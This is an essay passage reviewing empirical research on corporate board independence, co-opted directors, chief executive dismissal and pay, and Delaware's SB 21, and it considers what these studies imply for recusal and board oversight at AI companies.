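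This correlation doesn't show that the outsiders caused the dismissals. A chief executive powerful enough to survive bad results may also be able to fill the board with his own managers. Directors who care about their reputations may also prefer to join boards that already watch management closely, as Guo and Masulis (2019) suggest in *Board Structure and Monitoring*.

Later studies mostly found the same pattern, and some came closer to showing cause. Dahya, McConnell and Travlos (2002) found that British companies became quicker to replace chief executives after poor results once they adopted an official commission's recommendations on boards, but those companies had chosen to adopt them. Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis (2013) used differences in the number of suitable directors living near each company, which a chief executive can't easily influence. They found that independence led to closer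 monitoring and better performance, though they left out the largest quarter of companies, which can recruit from anywhere.

After the Enron scandal, the NYSE and Nasdaq required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and fully independent committees for nominations, pay and auditing. Some companies already complied, while others had to change their boards. Guo and Masulis followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009 and compared how the two groups changed, after matching them by industry and by how likely each company had been to comply early.

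Before the rules required an independent majority, companies without one were 1.5 percentage points more likely to dismiss their chief executive when stock performance fell from the top quarter's threshold to the bottom quarter's. After the rules, that increase grew by 2.4 points at these companies, relative to companies that had already complied. Among 1,000 companies that had lacked an independent majority, a fall of that size would have meant about 15 extra dismissals a year before the rules and about 39 after them, if nothing else had changed.

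Of the findings here, their result on nominating committees comes closest to testing recusal. Even on boards where most directors were already independent, chief executives' dismissals were more closely tied to poor performance once a fully independent committee chose the board candidates. The change was larger where the chief executive had previously sat on the nominating committee. Removing him from the selection of directors seems to have changed how the board later judged him.

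Other reforms arrived at the same time, and 95% of the companies that lacked an independent majority also lacked an independent nominating committee, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. More dismissals also don't necessarily mean better decisions. A larger gap for AI companies is that these studies measure whether boards punish low profits or falling share prices, whereas OpenAI's directors accused Sam Altman of a lack of candour, and Nvidia's chair gave Jensen Huang's personal conduct as the reason for his brief resignation in November 2026. A board that quickly dismisses a chief executive for losing money might still fail to act against one who misleads it while the company is profitable.

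### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Independence rules cover a director's ties to the company but include little about who brought him onto the board. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tried to measure this by dividing the number of directors appointed after the chief executive took office by the size of the board. If six of nine directors joined after he did, the share is two-thirds. The researchers call these directors "co-opted", on the theory that they feel some loyalty to the chief executive in office when they were chosen.

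"Co-opted Boards," a 2014 paper by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, examined directors who were co-opted, meaning they joined the board after the chief executive took office. It covered companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 47% of a board's directors were co-opted. A poor stock return raised the chance of the chief executive's dismissal nearly three times as much at that share as at 79%, one standard deviation higher. Where every director was co-opted, the link between returns and dismissal almost disappeared.

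Chief executives' pay also rose with the proportion of co-opted directors. A fully co-opted board was associated with about 22% more pay than a board with no co-opted directors, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion with about 7% more, or $345,000 a year. The extra pay didn't seem to compensate the chief executive for taking more risk, because his wealth was no more closely tied to the share price.

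The result that most challenges the listing rules is that independent directors appointed under the sitting chief executive were associated with weak monitoring, just as other co-opted directors were. Independent directors who joined the board before he took office were associated with lower chief executive pay and more dismissals of chief executives after poor returns.

The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on dismissal. Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive who left before 60 as dismissed, including those who left for a better job. In their data, when a company's shares had kept pace with the market, chief executives with more co-opted boards were *more* likely to leave early. This may partly reflect tenure, since the proportion of co-opted directors tends to rise the longer a chief executive stays.

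Length of service is another problem. When the researchers used the chief executive's years in office instead of the co-opted share, they found a similarly weaker link between returns and dismissal, but no effect on pay. A board that has watched a chief executive succeed for ten years has good reason to forgive one bad year, regardless of who appointed the directors.

The measure also can't show whether one founder-led AI lab has a tougher board than another. Someone who has run a company since its first day will have a share close to 100% after a few years, whether the directors are his friends or his sternest critics.

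### One reform, two conclusions

Coles and colleagues used the same exchange rules to test for causation and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Guo and Masulis. Companies that lacked an independent majority generally complied by adding directors. Because these directors all joined under the sitting chief executive, rules meant to make boards more independent also made them more co-opted. The researchers again found that a larger co-opted share weakened the link between returns and the chief executive's dismissal, and raised the chief executive's pay.

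Both papers could be right. The companies that had to change may have become tougher on average, but less so where newcomers filled more of the board. A director chosen by an independent committee also owes the chief executive less than one he picked himself, although both count equally toward the co-opted share.

Neither estimate deserves great confidence. In the test based on the exchange rules, the effect of co-option on dismissal met only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. The effect on pay was statistically stronger but implausibly large, since it implied that pay would more than double between a board with no co-opted directors and one made up entirely of them. Other changes in the same years probably explain some of that increase.

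Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, give a more general reason for caution. They had AI agents re-examine 324 finance and accounting papers based on 13 natural experiments (outside events, such as rule changes, that affect some companies and not others). The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates that claimed an effect in a particular direction. When the agents varied the analysis in defensible ways, an average of about a quarter of the versions kept both the published direction and a modest level of significance. The agents usually had to rebuild the data, which may explain some of the failures, and the 13 experiments didn't include the rules on board independence. However, the two papers on those rules use the same general method as many of the papers whose results failed these tests.

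According to Guo and Masulis, a 2010 paper by Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan found that board independence had no effect on the chief executive's total pay, and that companies forced by the exchange rules to set up an independent pay committee paid him more. These committees may have bargained badly, or chief executives may have wanted more money because their jobs had become less secure.

### What a tough board doesn't hear

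*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) makes the main theoretical argument for a board that is less independent of the chief executive. In its model, directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him. If he tells them that an important project is in trouble, they may help him fix it, but they could also use the information against him. That risk grows with their independence, so he tells more independent directors less. They then give worse advice and have less information to judge him by. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a friendlier board.

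This is a good argument against filling a board with hostile strangers, but a weak one against recusal. Keeping Holm out of the vote on her own supplier gives her no new reason to hide a failing project. The chance of dismissal might make her secretive, but she faces that whether or not she can vote on it.

Regular closed sessions could still make a chief executive more guarded. In *Executive sessions and CEO anxiety*, Rock quotes one who timed his directors' meetings without him. He felt safe if they finished in five minutes, and after 45 he got "really nervous". This is one anecdote, but it suggests that it would help to hold a session of similar length at every board meeting, so that the chief executive can't infer much from it.

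If information is the problem, the board could also hear from more than one executive. In *Home Alone*, Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues (2017) studied boards whose only insider is the chief executive, the most common arrangement in the S&P 500. Their sample covered 1,638 companies from 2003 to 2014, according to Wright State University's *Wright State business researchers contribute to study featured in Forbes* (2017). Chief executives on such boards received an average of $4.7 million in excess pay, 82% more than factors such as the company's size and industry would predict. Their companies also performed worse and had more financial misconduct.

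Posner (2017) notes that scrutiny from analysts and institutional investors reduced the effects on excess pay and performance, but not the effect on misconduct. The study can't rule out that domineering chief executives keep their colleagues off the board. But the finding fits what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the outside directors got much of their evidence through Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow board member. It also fits the general worry that outside directors who hear only from the chief executive have to rely on his account.

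*The bright side of co‐opted boards* confirms that dismissal and pay respond less to performance where more independent directors are co-opted, but finds that these companies innovate more, perhaps because managers can take risks without fearing for their jobs. Miah (2025), by contrast, links such boards to higher pay, poor financial results and stronger defences against takeovers. An AI lab's investors might reasonably want a chief executive who can survive a failed experiment, but that does not justify protecting one who hides the failure from the board.

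### Committees, deals and the price of SB 21

Delaware's SB 21 let researchers test how much investors value independent approval. Under the law, a controlling stockholder's deal usually needs approval from either an independent committee or the other shareholders, instead of both. If investors expect controllers to take more from their companies as a result, those companies' share prices should fall at once.

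*The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) is the source of the $700 billion estimate that the law's critics cited in court. It compares the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere, around 18 February 2025, the first trading day after the announcement. The Delaware companies did 1.4% worse, after allowing for differences such as size, profitability and debt.

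That average is weak evidence, because the study covers 2,000 companies but only one event. A comparison among Delaware companies is more persuasive, because those where a controller had most to gain from weaker rules did worse. Companies with a shareholder or group holding more than 15% of the votes did 1.5% worse than the rest, and companies with two classes of shares did 2.3% worse than those with one.

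Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff (2025), in *Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?*, found no difference in stock returns between Delaware companies and others in the S&P 500, either over the five weeks from the bill's introduction to its signing or on the main dates in between. Nor did they find one for companies with two share classes. Their analysis was much simpler than Khoo and Tallarita's and, as they admit, lacks the usual controls. Five weeks of ordinary price movements could easily hide a loss of 1.4%. The analysis also covers only very large companies, where abuse may be rarer. Khoo and Tallarita's study is better, but the disagreement over companies with two share classes weakens their best evidence.

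Neither study shows whether special committees get better terms. SB 21 also changed several other rules, and share prices reflect all the changes together. An average can also combine opposite effects. *What Europe can learn from the law economics of Delaware SB 21* (2026) distinguishes controllers whose vision benefits the other shareholders from those who drain value from the company, and laxer rules might help the first kind and encourage the second.

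### Which steps have researchers tested?

The evidence is uneven across the steps of a recusal.

| Step | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| Disclosing the stake | Experiments, which show that it can backfire when nothing else follows |
| Staying out of the choice of directors | A natural experiment, in which dismissals came to follow poor results more closely |
| Leaving pay to an independent committee | A natural experiment, in which pay rose |
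| Having disinterested directors or shareholders approve a deal | Share prices, with conflicting results |
| Giving up the papers, leaving the room and keeping away from staff | No direct test; the case rests on argument and on court records such as Tesla's |
| Holding executive sessions | No direct test; the exchanges required them of all listed companies along with their other reforms |

Researchers might be able to test directly whether sending the chief executive out of the room affects his pay. Nasdaq expressly requires him to leave while the committee debates his pay and the NYSE doesn't, so researchers could track pay at companies that switch exchanges. But companies don't switch at random, and many on the NYSE probably send him out anyway, so a small difference would be hard to interpret.

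Statistics will help less with AI labs. In Coles and colleagues' sample, about 2.5% of chief executives a year left before age 60. At that rate, five labs would together have about one such departure every eight years.
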